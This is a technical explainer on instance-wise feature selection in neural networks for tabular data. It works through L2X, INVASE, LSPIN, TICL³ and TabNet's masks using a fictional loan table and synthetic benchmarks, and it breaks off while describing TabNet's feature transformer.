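# Instance-wise feature selection in neural networks for tabular data, and how much it explains

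## What it means to select features for a single prediction

In instance-wise feature selection, a model chooses a few of the input variables separately for each case and makes its prediction from those. The list of chosen variables then serves as an explanation of the prediction. Researchers use the technique on images, text and tables. *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks for Tabular Data* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) describes tabular data as the foundation of many applications in finance and healthcare. It also says that neural networks for tabular data predict competitively but remain black boxes, meaning that people can see the inputs and outputs but very little of what happens in between.

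Each column of a table is a feature, such as age or income. Each row is an instance, and the model makes one prediction for it. The value to predict is the label. In the fictional loan table below, the label is whether the applicant later defaulted.

| Applicant | Age | Employment | Income | Years in job | Savings | Missed payments | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 34 | salaried | 52,000 | 6 | 3,000 | 0 | no |
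| B | 51 | self-employed | 38,000 | 12 | 1,500 | 3 | yes |
| C | 27 | salaried | 24,000 | 1 | 9,000 | 1 | yes |

Suppose that the risk of default among these borrowers depends on income and years in the job for salaried people, and on savings and missed payments for self-employed people. Age has no effect on the risk.

Lasso regression is a global method. It drives the weights of unhelpful features to zero, leaving one list of features for the whole table. A global list for the loan table has to contain all five features other than age. Instance-wise selection needs only three features per person: employment, income and years in the job for A, and employment, savings and missed payments for B. *Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) introduced the idea under the name "instancewise feature selection". Its method, L2X, requires the user to choose in advance how many features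 to select, and the number is the same for every row. *INVASE* (Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar, 2019) lets the number vary from row to row.

Employment is a control feature in this example, because it determines which other features matter. Such features probably occur in many real tables. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, in patients with chest pain. If the troponin level is abnormal, cardiac imaging is the natural basis for predicting whether the patient will die. If it is normal, the pain may have nothing to do with the heart, and a chest X-ray may be more informative.

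### Why a selection might explain a network

Many models of this kind have two parts. The selector takes in the whole row and outputs a mask, which is a list of weights, one per feature. Multiplying the row by the mask leaves a value unchanged where the weight is one and hides it where the weight is zero. The predictor then receives only the masked row. For applicant B, an ideal mask has ones for employment, savings and missed payments, and zeros elsewhere. (TabNet, the best-known network of this type for tables, does both jobs inside a single network and in several rounds.)

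The hope that this would make networks understandable rests on that bottleneck. *Instance-wise Feature Selection*, a set of lecture slides from the Munich statistics group SLDS LMU, argues that the selection is unambiguously the explanation because the predictor depends solely on the masked input. By this argument, if the predictor never received B's age, then age cannot have counted against B. But the selector did receive B's age, and its choice of features can pass information about it to the predictor, a fault that researchers call leakage.

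There were other reasons for optimism. Statisticians had long found sparse models, those with few non-zero parameters, easier to understand, according to *Interpretable machine learning* by Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), who also warn against interpreting a sparse set that changes when the data change slightly. A trained selector is also faster than some of the usual alternatives, because it explains a row in one pass, whereas Chen and colleagues counted thousands of model evaluations per row for those methods.

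Instance-wise feature selection suits tables because their columns already have names. A mask over the loan table gives a short list of named columns, while a mask over a photograph gives scattered pixels that somebody has to interpret. *TabNet* (Arık and Pfister, 2021) illustrates this with the Adult Census Income table, where the task is to predict a person's income level. One stage of its example network uses features related to occupation, and another uses features related to investments.

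### The formal goal

Write $x$ for a row with $d$ values, $x_1$ to $x_d$, and $y$ for its label. Let $S$ be a set of column numbers, $|S|$ the number of columns in it, and $x_S$ the row's values in those columns alone. Then $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability of each possible label given the whole row, and $p(y \mid x_S)$ is its probability given only the chosen values. The goal, as Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, state it, is to find for each row the smallest $|S|$ that satisfies

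$$p(y \mid x_S) = p(y \mid x).$$

The features selected for a single prediction should be enough that a person who knew only their values would give the label the same odds as a person who knew the entire row.

Suppose that 60% of self-employed people with applicant B's savings and three missed payments default, and that also knowing B's age, income and years in the job doesn't change this figure. Then employment, savings and missed payments satisfy the equation. Without missed payments, the probability becomes an average over self-employed people with B's savings and any payment record, perhaps 25%, and the equation fails. It also fails without employment, because the average then includes salaried people, for whom savings are irrelevant. The same three features would be the right ones even if B had repaid, because the equation concerns the probability of default.

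The smallest set need not be unique. If the table held both monthly and annual income, either column could be selected for applicant A, and the definition doesn't favour one over the other. Exact equality is also impractical, because nearly every column of a real table shifts the probability a little, so the smallest set that satisfies the equation exactly could be most of the row. Practitioners therefore accept some loss of accuracy to get a smaller set. In their tests on images, Jethani and colleagues chose the smallest selection that kept accuracy within 5% of a model with access to every feature.

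### Explaining the data or explaining a model

As Jethani and colleagues note, the symbol $p$ can stand for either the population from which the data come or a trained model. Suppose the bank's network has wrongly learned to mark down older applicants, although age has no bearing on default. The smallest set of features for the data leaves age out, but the smallest set for the network may have to include it. An economist studying default wants the set for the data, while Applicant B, who is asking why the bank said no, wants the set for the network.

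Researchers have long argued over the same choice in attribution, the more common way of explaining single predictions. Selection returns a set of features, while attribution gives every feature a score for its influence on the prediction. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) treats both as ways of simulating what happens when features are missing. SHAP, the best-known attribution method, starts with no feature known, reveals the row's values one at a time, records how much the model's expected output changes at each step, and averages those changes over many orders of revealing. Turning a SHAP ranking into a selection requires choosing a cutoff. In their comparisons, Ellinson and colleagues had to set the number of features SHAP returned, whereas their own method keeps any feature whose mask weight exceeds 0.5.

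SHAP needs stand-in values for the features it has not yet revealed. It can draw them from people who resemble the applicant in the features already known, or draw them without regard to those features, which breaks the correlations in the data. The choice can change which features receive credit. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model on health-survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income ratio, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not an input, and it received no credit when the stand-ins ignored the correlations. It did receive credit when they preserved the correlations, because body mass index varies with features that the model does use.

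They then tried both versions on a large set of LendingClub loans. For each applicant, they reset the highest-ranked features to the average, one after another, and tracked the predicted risk of default. It fell much faster with the ranking that ignored correlations, which is close to what one would expect, since the test measured the model's own output. On a cancer task with simulated drug responses determined by 40 of 1,000 genes, the ranking that accounted for correlations recovered more of the true genes. They concluded that the choice depends on the purpose, and that being "true to the model" is best for most explanations of AI systems.

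*Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021) argues that explanations like the one in the loan example abstract the model from the setting in which people use it, and so help little in judging its effects on real populations. The objection has some merit. A borrower who changes jobs usually changes income and savings too, so an explanation that changes one column at a time describes the model's arithmetic better than it describes the borrower's options. But an explanation of the network's decision has to start with that arithmetic.

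Murdoch and colleagues separate models whose own form makes them understandable from post hoc methods, which extract information from a finished model. Selectors can be either kind, but the two learn from different targets. *Explainability as statistical inference* (Senetaire, Garreau and colleagues, 2022) describes a built-in selector as learning the fewest features that bring the prediction close to the true label. A post hoc selector learns the fewest that reproduce a given model's output. The two kinds can be built in almost the same way. In *Post-Hoc Feature Selection Layer for Neural Networks Interpretability*, Suwa and Silveira e Silva (2026) took a layer of feature weights designed for training inside a network and attached it to networks whose own weights they had frozen.

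However an explanation is produced, it is faithful if it captures the model's true decision-making process. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) uses this definition and warns that people who rely on an unfaithful explanation may draw wrong conclusions and act on them. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing. An explanation can easily be one without the other. If the bank tells B that missed payments decided the outcome, loan officers will find this convincing even if the network actually relied on age. The same officers would think a faithful list with age at the top was a mistake.

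### Six tables with known answers

Nobody knows the correct $S$ for the rows of a real loan table, so researchers test selectors on artificial tables in which they decide the answer themselves. The standard ones go by the names Syn1 to Syn6. Every row has eleven features, $X_1$ to $X_{11}$, each an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A formula turns some of them into a number $U$, and the label is 1 with probability

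$$P(Y=1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{U}},$$

so that a large $U$ makes the label 1 unlikely.

| Table | Formula for $U$ | Features that matter |
|---|---|---|
| Syn1 | $X_1 X_2$ | 1 and 2 |
| Syn2 | $X_3^2 + X_4^2 + X_5^2 + X_6^2 - 4$ | 3 to 6 |
| Syn3 | $-10\sin(0.2X_7) + \lvert X_8 \rvert + X_9 + e^{-X_{10}} - 2.4$ | 7 to 10 |
| Syn4 | Syn1's if $X_{11} < 0$, otherwise Syn2's | 11, with 1 and 2 or with 3 to 6 |
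| Syn5 | Syn1's if $X_{11} < 0$, otherwise Syn3's | 11, with 1 and 2 or with 7 to 10 |
| Syn6 | Syn2's if $X_{11} < 0$, otherwise Syn3's | 11, with 3 to 6 or with 7 to 10 |

In Syn1 to Syn3 the same features matter in every row, so a global method could in principle find them. In Syn1, however, a method that examines features one at a time will miss both $X_1$ and $X_2$, because neither carries any information about the label alone and only their product does.

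Syn4 has the same structure as the loan table, with feature 11 in the role of employment. Consider a row in which $X_1 = 1$, $X_2 = 2$, features 3 to 6 all equal 0.5, and $X_{11} = -0.3$. Since $X_{11}$ is negative, Syn1's formula applies, $U$ is 2, and the label is 1 with probability 0.12. If $X_{11}$ were $+0.3$ and the other features stayed the same, Syn2's formula would apply, $U$ would be $-3$, and the probability would be 0.95. A person who knew features 1 to 6 but not feature 11 could only average the two cases and say 0.54. Feature 11 therefore belongs in $S$ for every row, even though only its sign matters. The correct set has three members when $X_{11}$ is negative (1, 2 and 11) and five otherwise (3 to 6 and 11), while a global list would need all seven.

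Chen and colleagues built four similar tables for *Learning to Explain*, with ten features and somewhat different constants. They drew the control feature from two clusters, centred at $-3$ and $+3$, so the two kinds of row were well separated. In Syn4 to Syn6, the control feature comes from a single cluster that spans the boundary at zero, and many rows lie close to that boundary.

The known answers describe the data, not the network. A network that has learned Syn4 badly may rely on feature 9, and a mask that lists feature 9 is then faithful to the network but wrong according to the known answers. The eleven features are also independent, which is a simplification because columns in real tables tend to be correlated. To get closer to real conditions, Ellinson and colleagues kept the feature values from a table of 30,000 credit-card holders with 23 features, but replaced the record of who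 defaulted with labels computed from the Syn formulas. They used strongly correlated columns, including bills and payments from successive months, as features 1 to 10, and the cardholder's age as feature 11.

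## Training one network to choose features for another

An eleven-column table such as Syn4 allows 2,048 different selections of features for every row, and a table with 100 columns allows about $10^{30}$, which is too many to try. L2X, INVASE and their successors instead train a selector to propose a selection, which they score by how well a predictor can guess the label from it.

In one round of training, the selector receives all six of applicant B's values and outputs a score for each column. A random draw turns the scores into a mask $s$, and the predictor turns the masked row, $x \odot s$, into a probability of default. B defaulted, so a high probability is good. The training program then adjusts both networks slightly and moves on to other applicants.

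Jethani and colleagues express the goal of this training in one formula that covers both L2X and INVASE. With a penalty on the number of features, the program maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim q(s\mid x)}\Big[\log p_\theta(y\mid x\odot s)-\lambda\,|s|\Big].$$

Here $q$ is the probability the selector assigns to each possible mask, $p_\theta$ is the probability the predictor assigns to the true label, and $|s|$ is the number of chosen features. The two $\mathbb{E}$s average over the rows of the table and over the random masks. The logarithm, or log-likelihood, is zero when the predictor assigns the true label a probability of 1, and it falls as that probability decreases.

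The number $\lambda$ is the penalty for each selected feature. In the earlier example, 60% of people like B default, but the predicted probability is only 25% if the missed payments are unknown. Predicting 0.6 gives an average log-likelihood of $0.6\ln 0.6+0.4\ln 0.4=-0.67$ over such people, while predicting 0.25 gives $-0.95$. Knowing about the missed payments therefore raises the average log-likelihood by about 0.27, and training should keep that feature as long as $\lambda$ is lower than this.

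The bank needs a new predictor because its existing network learned from complete rows, and rows with missing features are unlike anything in its training data. One option is to train the predictor on random subsets of the features. Fumanal-Idocin, Fernandez-Peralta and Andreu-Perez (2025) point out in *Model-Agnostic Dynamic Feature Selection with Uncertainty Quantification* that such a predictor must handle every subset and may do worse on a particular one than a predictor specialized for it. They study a different setting, in which a system acquires features one at a time. Training the predictor jointly with the selector produces a specialized predictor, but the selector may try only a small fraction of the subsets, which leaves the predictor weak on the rest. Jethani and colleagues proved that joint training also permits leakage.

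The yes-or-no choice still makes the selector hard to train. Neural networks learn by gradients. For each weight, the program calculates how the objective would change if the weight changed slightly, and moves the weight in the better direction. Suppose the selector gives savings a score of 0.48 and the rule is to select everything above 0.5. Raising the score to 0.49 changes nothing, so the gradient is zero. At 0.5 the mask jumps and the gradient doesn't exist. The predictor can learn as usual, but the gradient doesn't show which way to change the selector's weights. L2X and LSPIN replace the jump with something smoother, while INVASE keeps it and learns from the results of random trials.

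### L2X: a fixed number of features

Chen and colleagues designed L2X to explain a model that already exists, so it trains on that model's outputs instead of the true labels. The user sets the number of features, $k$, and this replaces the price $\lambda$. The selector should find the $k$ features that have the highest mutual information with the output, meaning that knowing them removes the most uncertainty about it. In symbols,

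$$I(X_S;Y)=\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(Y\mid X_S)\big]+c\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(Y\mid X_S)\big]+c,$$

where $c$ doesn't depend on the selection. Computing $p(Y\mid X_S)$ would mean averaging the model's output over everybody who shares the chosen values, which is rarely feasible. L2X puts the predictor's probability $p_\theta$ in its place. A wrong probability can only lower the average: a predictor that answers 0.5 for people like B gets $-0.69$ instead of $-0.67$. The right-hand side is thus a lower bound, and training pushes it up.

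Covert and colleagues add that the information-based interpretation holds only if the explained model gives the true probability of the label and the predictor gives the true probability of the label given the chosen features. The bank's network is imperfect, so it does not meet this condition. In that case, L2X finds a set of features from which a second network can reproduce the bank network's outputs.

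To get gradients through the choice, L2X uses the Gumbel-Softmax technique, which draws from what statisticians call a Concrete distribution. Suppose the selector assigns the probabilities $p_i$ in the table below to B's six features. The program draws a random number $u_i$ between 0 and 1 for each feature and computes the noise $G_i=-\log(-\log u_i)$. The weight of feature $i$ is then

$$C_i=\frac{\exp\{(\log p_i+G_i)/\tau\}}{\sum_j \exp\{(\log p_j+G_j)/\tau\}},$$

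where $\tau$ is a setting called the temperature. In this draw, employment got $u=0.8$, which makes its noise 1.50.

| Feature | $p_i$ | $G_i$ | $\log p_i+G_i$ | Weight at $\tau=1$ | Weight at $\tau=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.05 | −0.19 | −3.18 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Employment | 0.25 | 1.50 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| Income | 0.05 | 0.67 | −2.32 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Years in job | 0.05 | −0.64 | −3.64 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
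| Savings | 0.25 | 0.23 | −1.16 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Missed payments | 0.35 | 0.37 | −0.68 | 0.24 | 0.00 |

Employment gets the largest weight in this draw even though missed payments had the higher probability. Another draw would have different noise and might favor a different feature. Because the noise comes from outside the selector, the weights change smoothly with the selector's scores, and ordinary gradient training works. Setting the temperature involves a compromise between a usable gradient and a clean choice of feature. At 1, raising employment's score by 0.1 raises its weight from 0.53 to 0.56, which is a usable gradient, but the mask is far from a clean choice. At 0.1, the value Chen and colleagues used, the mask is almost a clean choice, but employment's weight is already 0.9997, so the same increase in score hardly changes it.

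Each draw selects one feature, so for $k=3$ the program makes three independent draws and gives each feature the largest of its three weights. If two draws select employment and one selects missed payments, only two features in the mask have a weight near one, so $k$ is the maximum number of features selected during training. After training, the program adds no noise, and the explanation consists of the $k$ features with the highest scores, here missed payments, employment and savings.

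Chen and colleagues compared L2X with five other methods, including SHAP, on their four artificial tables. They set $k$ to the true number of relevant features, which a user would not know. L2X did best on two tables, including the one with a control feature, and was among the best on the other two. They also applied L2X to a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Given only the ten words L2X selected, out of 231 in an average review, the network gave the same classification as it did for the full review more than 90% of the time. People who read the ten words agreed with the network on 84.4% of the reviews. The selected words are evidently enough to produce the classification, although a different ten might have been enough too.

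### INVASE: learning from random trials

Yoon and colleagues wanted the number of selected features to vary between rows. Yoon's doctoral thesis, *End-to-End Machine Learning Frameworks for Medicine* (2020), describes their method, INVASE, in detail. The selector outputs a separate probability for each feature, and an independent random draw with that probability decides whether the feature is kept. The masks contain only zeros and ones, even in training. The predictor receives the mask along with the masked row because it could not otherwise tell a hidden savings value from savings of zero.

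INVASE never computes a gradient through the draw. It gives each mask a cost and makes expensive masks less likely, a technique from reinforcement learning known as actor-critic. Suppose a draw for B selects employment, savings, missed payments and age, and the predictor then puts the probability of default at 0.55. Its loss is $-\ln 0.55=0.60$. A third network, the baseline, receives the whole row and answers 0.60, for a loss of 0.51. With $\lambda=0.1$, the cost of the mask is

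$$(0.60-0.51)+0.1\times 4=0.49.$$

If another draw leaves out age and the predictor outputs 0.60, the loss is only 0.30. The program changes the selector's weights to lower the probability of each mask drawn, in proportion to that mask's loss. The mask that includes age has the larger loss, so the update lowers its probability more, and over many rounds the probability of selecting age falls.

The baseline makes this process less noisy. Some applicants are hard to predict whatever the mask, and without a baseline the selector would receive a large loss for every mask it tried on them. Subtracting the baseline's loss leaves the part that depends on the choice of features, and it doesn't change which selector is best. Yoon presents INVASE as minimising a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the prediction from the chosen features departs from the prediction with all of them, and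 contrasts this with the mutual information in L2X. The methods differ less than this suggests because, as Jethani and colleagues observe, they solve the same constrained problem, with features limited by a penalty in INVASE and by a fixed number in L2X.

Yoon tested INVASE on Syn1 to Syn6, with 10,000 rows for training and 10,000 for testing. The results for the three tables with a control feature, with $k$ set to 4 for L2X in Syn4 and Syn5 and to 5 in Syn6, were these:

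| Table | Relevant features found, INVASE | Irrelevant share of selection, INVASE | Relevant features found, L2X | Irrelevant share of selection, L2X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syn4 | 99.8% | 10.3% | 79.5% | 21.8% |
| Syn5 | 84.8% | 1.1% | 74.8% | 26.3% |
| Syn6 | 90.1% | 7.4% | 83.3% | 16.7% |

About half of L2X's 20-point deficit on Syn4 in that table comes from selecting the same number of features for every row. Half the rows have three relevant features and half have five, so a method that always selects four can find at most 90% of them on average. In Syn6, every row has five relevant features, and the gap is much smaller.

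INVASE had a characteristic failure in Syn5. In rows where feature 11 is negative, the relevant features are 1, 2 and 11, but INVASE found only 69.2% of them because it almost never selected feature 11. Yoon's explanation is that only the selector needed feature 11, to decide which other features to select. The predictor didn't need it because the two formulas in Syn5 use entirely different features, so the selected features already indicate which formula applies. In the loan table, employment could be missing from the explanation for the same reason.

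INVASE's advantage over L2X grew with the number of columns. When Yoon added 89 irrelevant features to Syn1, INVASE still found both relevant features in every row, while the share L2X found fell from 100% to 6.1%. Syn4 became difficult for INVASE too. It found 66.3% of the relevant features, and 40.5% of the features it selected were irrelevant.

INVASE improved predictions modestly on real medical records. Yoon used 31 features from each of 40,409 heart-failure patients to predict death within three years. The AUROC, which is the probability that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived, was 0.722 with INVASE and 0.720 without. For 38,001 people from prostate cancer screening, the ten-year AUROC rose from 0.657 to 0.673. In the heart-failure data, the average selection probability was 42.5%, or about 13 features per patient, which is a lot to read as an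 explanation of one prediction.

### LSPIN: noisy gates

*Locally Sparse Neural Networks for Tabular Biomedical Data* (Yang, Lindenbaum and Kluger, 2021) restricts each prediction to a few features, both to prevent overfitting and to explain the prediction. Biomedical tables often have thousands of columns and fewer than a hundred rows, and neural networks tend to overfit them by learning accidental patterns in the training rows. The paper's network, LSPIN, therefore makes the predictions itself and trains on the true labels.

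The selector outputs a number $\mu$ between −1 and 1 for each feature of the row. The mask entry, or gate, is

$$z=\max\big(0,\min(1,\;0.5+\mu+\epsilon)\big),$$

where $\epsilon$ is random noise with mean zero and a fixed standard deviation $\sigma$. The sum is clipped so that it never leaves the range from 0 to 1. Take $\sigma=0.5$, the value that *Hybrid Autoencoders for Tabular Data* (2025) uses for the same gate. If $\mu=0.2$ for B's savings and the noise is −0.3, the gate is 0.4. Between the limits it moves in step with $\mu$, so the gradient passes through. If the noise is +0.6, the sum is 1.3, the gate is 1, and a slight change in $\mu$ has no effect in that round.

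Noise also allows training to retry rejected features. With $\mu=-0.7$ and no noise, the gate would stay shut throughout training, even if the feature was useful. Noise of +0.4 opens the gate to 0.2 for one round.

The penalty must also be smooth, but the number of open gates changes in jumps, so Yang and colleagues use the expected number instead. A gate is open with probability $\Phi((\mu+0.5)/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma=0.5$, this is 84% at $\mu=0$ and 16% at $\mu=-1$. The penalty is the sum of these probabilities over all features, multiplied by a weight $\lambda_1$.

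A further penalty, with its own weight $\lambda_2$, discourages different masks for rows that are similar by a definition the user must supply. On images of handwritten digits, which Yang and colleagues treated as a table with 784 columns, a weight of 0.1 reduced their measure of instability from 0.256 to 0.065 and lowered accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points. Stability matters for explanations because two applicants with nearly the same finances would have reason to distrust a bank that explained its decisions to them in unrelated ways.

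After training, the program removes the noise. Most gates are then exactly 0 or 1, because during training the noise makes values near the middle fluctuate, which makes prediction harder.

Yang and colleagues tested LSPIN on three artificial tables from earlier papers and two of their own, each with fewer than 2,000 training rows. They report F1, a score that is 1 when a method selects all the relevant features and no others. On the three older tables, LSPIN scored between 0.86 and 0.98, INVASE between 0.54 and 0.70, and L2X between 0.25 and 0.80. INVASE looks far weaker here than in Yoon's thesis, where it had at least five times as many training rows. Each method did best in tests run by its inventors, and the amount of data appears to affect the ranking.

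They also used six real datasets with 2,000 to 5,748 columns. LLSPIN, a version of LSPIN with a linear predictor, had the best median rank for accuracy among 13 methods, though some of the differences were slight. On a colon cancer dataset with 13 test patients, LLSPIN averaged 83.9% and an ordinary neural network 81.5%, a difference of less than one patient. On TOX-171, which has four classes, LLSPIN averaged 92.6% and the ordinary network 62.6%. The nonlinear LSPIN reached 90.3% on TOX-171 with a median of one selected feature per row, out of 5,748. That may be a real finding about the data, but it could also be leakage, because a selector can pick a different column for each class.

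The masks varied between patients. In a breast cancer survival model built with LLSPIN, the selected features included age and tumour size for 57.2% of patients, while for 1.2% the only selected feature was the lymph node ratio.

### Hard and soft masks

A hard mask contains only zeros and ones, while a soft mask can also contain weights in between. Only a weight of zero hides a feature's value from the predictor, so a small weight doesn't guarantee a small influence. For example, if the mask entry for B's savings of 1,500 is 0.02, the predictor receives 30, which it can multiply by 50 to recover the original value.

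| Method | What the user sets | Mask during training | Result for a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2X | Number of features, temperature | Soft, close to hard at low temperature | The $k$ highest-scoring features |
| INVASE | Price per feature | Hard, drawn at random | A selection probability for each feature |
| LSPIN | Price per feature, price of instability, measure of similarity, noise level | Zeros, ones and values in between | Gates mostly at 0 or 1, number varies |

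Soft masks are easier to train because gradients can pass through them. With INVASE's hard masks, the selector learns only from the losses of the masks it samples, so its gradients vary a great deal between training steps. Chen and colleagues chose the Concrete distribution partly because it had shown lower variance in practice. LSPIN is a reasonable compromise for tables, since clipping produces true zeros while gates between 0 and 1 still carry a gradient, though users have to check for gates that remain between 0 and 1 after training.

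### Newer designs for tables

Stochastic gates are still in use. *Hybrid Autoencoders for Tabular Data* combines a neural network with a decision tree and gives each level of the tree its own selector, so different levels can use different features of the same row. *GRAFT* (2026), a model for survival times, applies one set of gates to all patients instead of choosing features for each one, because its purpose is to find the features that matter in the population.

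Other recent networks have no mask to read. *TabNSM* (2026) describes a network in which the features interact sparsely, in a pattern that depends on the row. To show which features mattered, the paper uses attributions computed from gradients after training. In the resulting heatmap, different features score highly for different rows, which suggests instance-wise selection, but a low score doesn't prove that the network ignored the feature's value.

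A more radical change is to drop the selector network, as *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) does with a method called TICL³. It starts from a tabular foundation model, a large network that can predict labels in a new table from examples, without further training. TICL³ fits one linear formula to the foundation model's predictions for the whole table. For each new row, it then finds the training rows whose representations in the foundation model are most similar to the new row's, and fits a second linear formula to the first formula's errors on those rows. Both fits favour coefficients of exactly zero, which exclude features as a mask would.

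The prediction is the sum of the two formulas. Suppose the shared formula adds 0.05 to the default score for each missed payment, and the correction for people like B adds another 0.03. If the average applicant has missed 0.5 payments, B's three missed payments contribute $0.08\times(3-0.5)=0.20$. This contribution shows the direction and size of the feature's effect on the prediction, whereas LSPIN and INVASE show only that the feature was used.

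Over 386 evaluations on classification tables, TICL³ was on average 1.1 percentage points less accurate than the foundation model, a small loss for a formula that people can read. It beat CatBoost, a strong method based on decision trees, in 266 of them. But Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the contributions don't explain how each feature influenced the choice of similar rows or the fitted coefficients. B's age could alter every coefficient in the formula by putting B in a group of older borrowers, even if the contribution listed for age were zero.

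## How TabNet computes its masks and turns them into importance scores

TabNet goes over each row in several rounds, called decision steps. At each step it computes a mask, multiplies the row by that mask and processes the result. Part of the output goes towards the prediction, and the rest determines the next mask. TabNet uses no random draws and no separate selector network, and the whole network trains on the true labels by ordinary gradient methods.

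Arık and Pfister modeled TabNet on decision trees. A tree for the loan table might check whether an applicant has missed more than one payment and then whether savings are below 2,000. Standard neural-network parts can do the same, using one mask that lets through only the missed payments and another that lets through only the savings. A layer behind each mask compares the value with a threshold, and adding up the results gives the decision. TabNet loosens this arrangement by letting a mask cover several features, with weights between 0 and 1, and differ from row to row.

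The rest of this section follows applicant B through two decision steps. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the bank's table has only three features.

| Feature | B's value | Average | Standard deviation | Standardised value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 3 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 2.0 |
| Savings | 1,500 | 4,000 | 5,000 | −0.5 |
| Age | 51 | 37 | 14 | 1.0 |

The last column comes from batch normalisation. For each feature, TabNet subtracts the average over a batch of rows and divides by the standard deviation, so 0 represents an average applicant. TabNet then applies a learned scale and shift, which this example omits. Below, $x$ is the standardised row $(2.0, -0.5, 1.0)$. Categories such as employment must first be converted to numbers, which TabNet learns during training. Arık and Pfister give the example of a feature whose three categories become 0.4, 0.1 and −0.2.

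### The first pass

TabNet computes each mask from the output of the step before, but step 1 has no step before it. In the paper's architecture diagram, the standardised row therefore goes through an extra block of layers, a feature transformer, before step 1 and without any mask. The result is two lists of numbers,

$$\big[d[0],\,a[0]\big]=f_0(x),$$

where $f_0$ is the feature transformer. TabNet discards $d[0]$ and computes the first mask from $a[0]$.

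Programmers who have rebuilt TabNet do the same. *tab network*, the source code of an R version, runs the complete row through a block named the initial splitter before the loop over decision steps, and keeps only the second list. sciengineer (2023), in *The mask tensor M in script needs to be transformed*, quotes a PyTorch version with an equivalent line. PyTorch Frame's *Source code for torch_frame.nn.models.tabnet* also includes the unmasked pass, as does a TensorFlow version by aruberts, with a comment that the first transformer doesn't contribute to the output. B's age therefore goes through part of the network before any mask can hide it, which makes leakage possible.

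### From scores to a mask

A small block called the attentive transformer, $h_i$, turns the list from the previous step into one score per feature. It consists of one layer of learned weights followed by batch normalisation. TabNet multiplies each score by a number called the prior scale, $P$, which depends on how much earlier steps have used the feature. Before step 1 every prior scale is 1. The mask at step $i$ is

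$$M[i]=\mathrm{sparsemax}\big(P[i-1]\odot h_i(a[i-1])\big),$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry.

Sparsemax turns any list of scores into weights that are never negative and add up to 1. Martins and Astudillo (2016), in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, define it as the list of such weights that lies closest to the scores:

$$\mathrm{sparsemax}(z)=\arg\min_{p}\lVert p-z\rVert^2\quad\text{with } p_j\ge 0,\ \textstyle\sum_j p_j=1.$$

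Computing it is easier than this suggests. The same number $\tau$ comes off every score, and anything that falls below zero becomes zero:

$$\mathrm{sparsemax}_j(z)=\max(0,\;z_j-\tau).$$

The threshold $\tau$ has to make the weights add up to 1. To find it, sort the scores from highest to lowest, $z_{(1)}\ge z_{(2)}\ge\dots$, and let $k$ be the largest number for which

$$1+k\,z_{(k)}>z_{(1)}+\dots+z_{(k)}.$$

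Then $\tau$ is the sum of the top $k$ scores, minus 1, divided by $k$.

Suppose B's scores at step 1 are 1.0 for missed payments, 0.8 for savings and 0.1 for age. The condition holds for $k=2$, since $1+1.6$ is more than 1.8, and fails for $k=3$, since $1+0.3$ is less than 1.9. Only missed payments and savings therefore get nonzero weights, and $\tau=(1.8-1)/2=0.4$.

| Feature | Score | Sparsemax weight | Softmax weight |
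|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.45 |
| Savings | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.37 |
| Age | 0.1 | 0 | 0.18 |

Softmax, the usual way to turn scores into weights, divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. An exponential is never zero, so softmax can't mask a feature completely. Sparsemax can set weights to exactly zero, and the gaps between the scores determine how many features keep a nonzero weight. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the weights, but if one score is at least 1 higher than all the others, its feature gets all the weight.

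Training can adjust the weights of the features that got through. If the score for missed payments rises by 0.1, $\tau$ rises by 0.05 and the weights become 0.65 and 0.35. Raising the score for age from 0.1 to 0.2 changes nothing, because age is still below the threshold of 0.4. The gradient for a hidden feature's score is therefore zero, which is the problem LSPIN addresses with noise. TabNet has no noise, but it uses the same layer to compute scores for every applicant, so if age gets through for other applicants, training on their rows also changes the age score for B.

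PyTorch Frame's version of TabNet uses softmax instead of sparsemax, so no feature gets a weight of zero at any step. A comment in PyTorch Frame gives better performance as the reason. If the table contains any categorical columns, this version also turns each column into two numbers by default. The mask has a separate entry for each number, so users have to combine a column's two entries to get its weight. The R version uses sparsemax by default and also offers entmax, another masking function.

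### Processing the masked row

Multiplying B's row by the first mask gives $(1.2, -0.2, 0)$. This goes into the feature transformer for step 1, which again returns two lists:

$$\big[d[i],\,a[i]\big]=f_i\big(M[i]\odot x\big).$$

The first list, $d[i]$, is the step's contribution to the prediction, and the second, $a[i]$, determines the next mask. Users choose the length of each. For the Adult Census Income table, Arık and Pfister used five steps, with 16 numbers in each list.

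A typical feature transformer has four layers in a row. All the steps share the first two, and each step has its own copy of the last two. Sharing saves parameters, and it makes sense because every step works with the same columns. Each layer forms weighted sums of its inputs, applies batch normalisation and ends with a gated linear unit. This unit takes two of the normalised sums, $u$ and $v$, and returns

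$$u\times\frac{1}{1+e^{-v}}.$$

The fraction is always between 0 and 1, so $v$ controls how much of $u$ the layer passes on. With $u=2$, the result is 1.0 if $v=0$ and 0.09 if $v=-3$. From the second layer on, the network adds a layer's input to its output and multiplies the total by $\sqrt{0.5}$, which keeps the numbers from growing from layer to layer.

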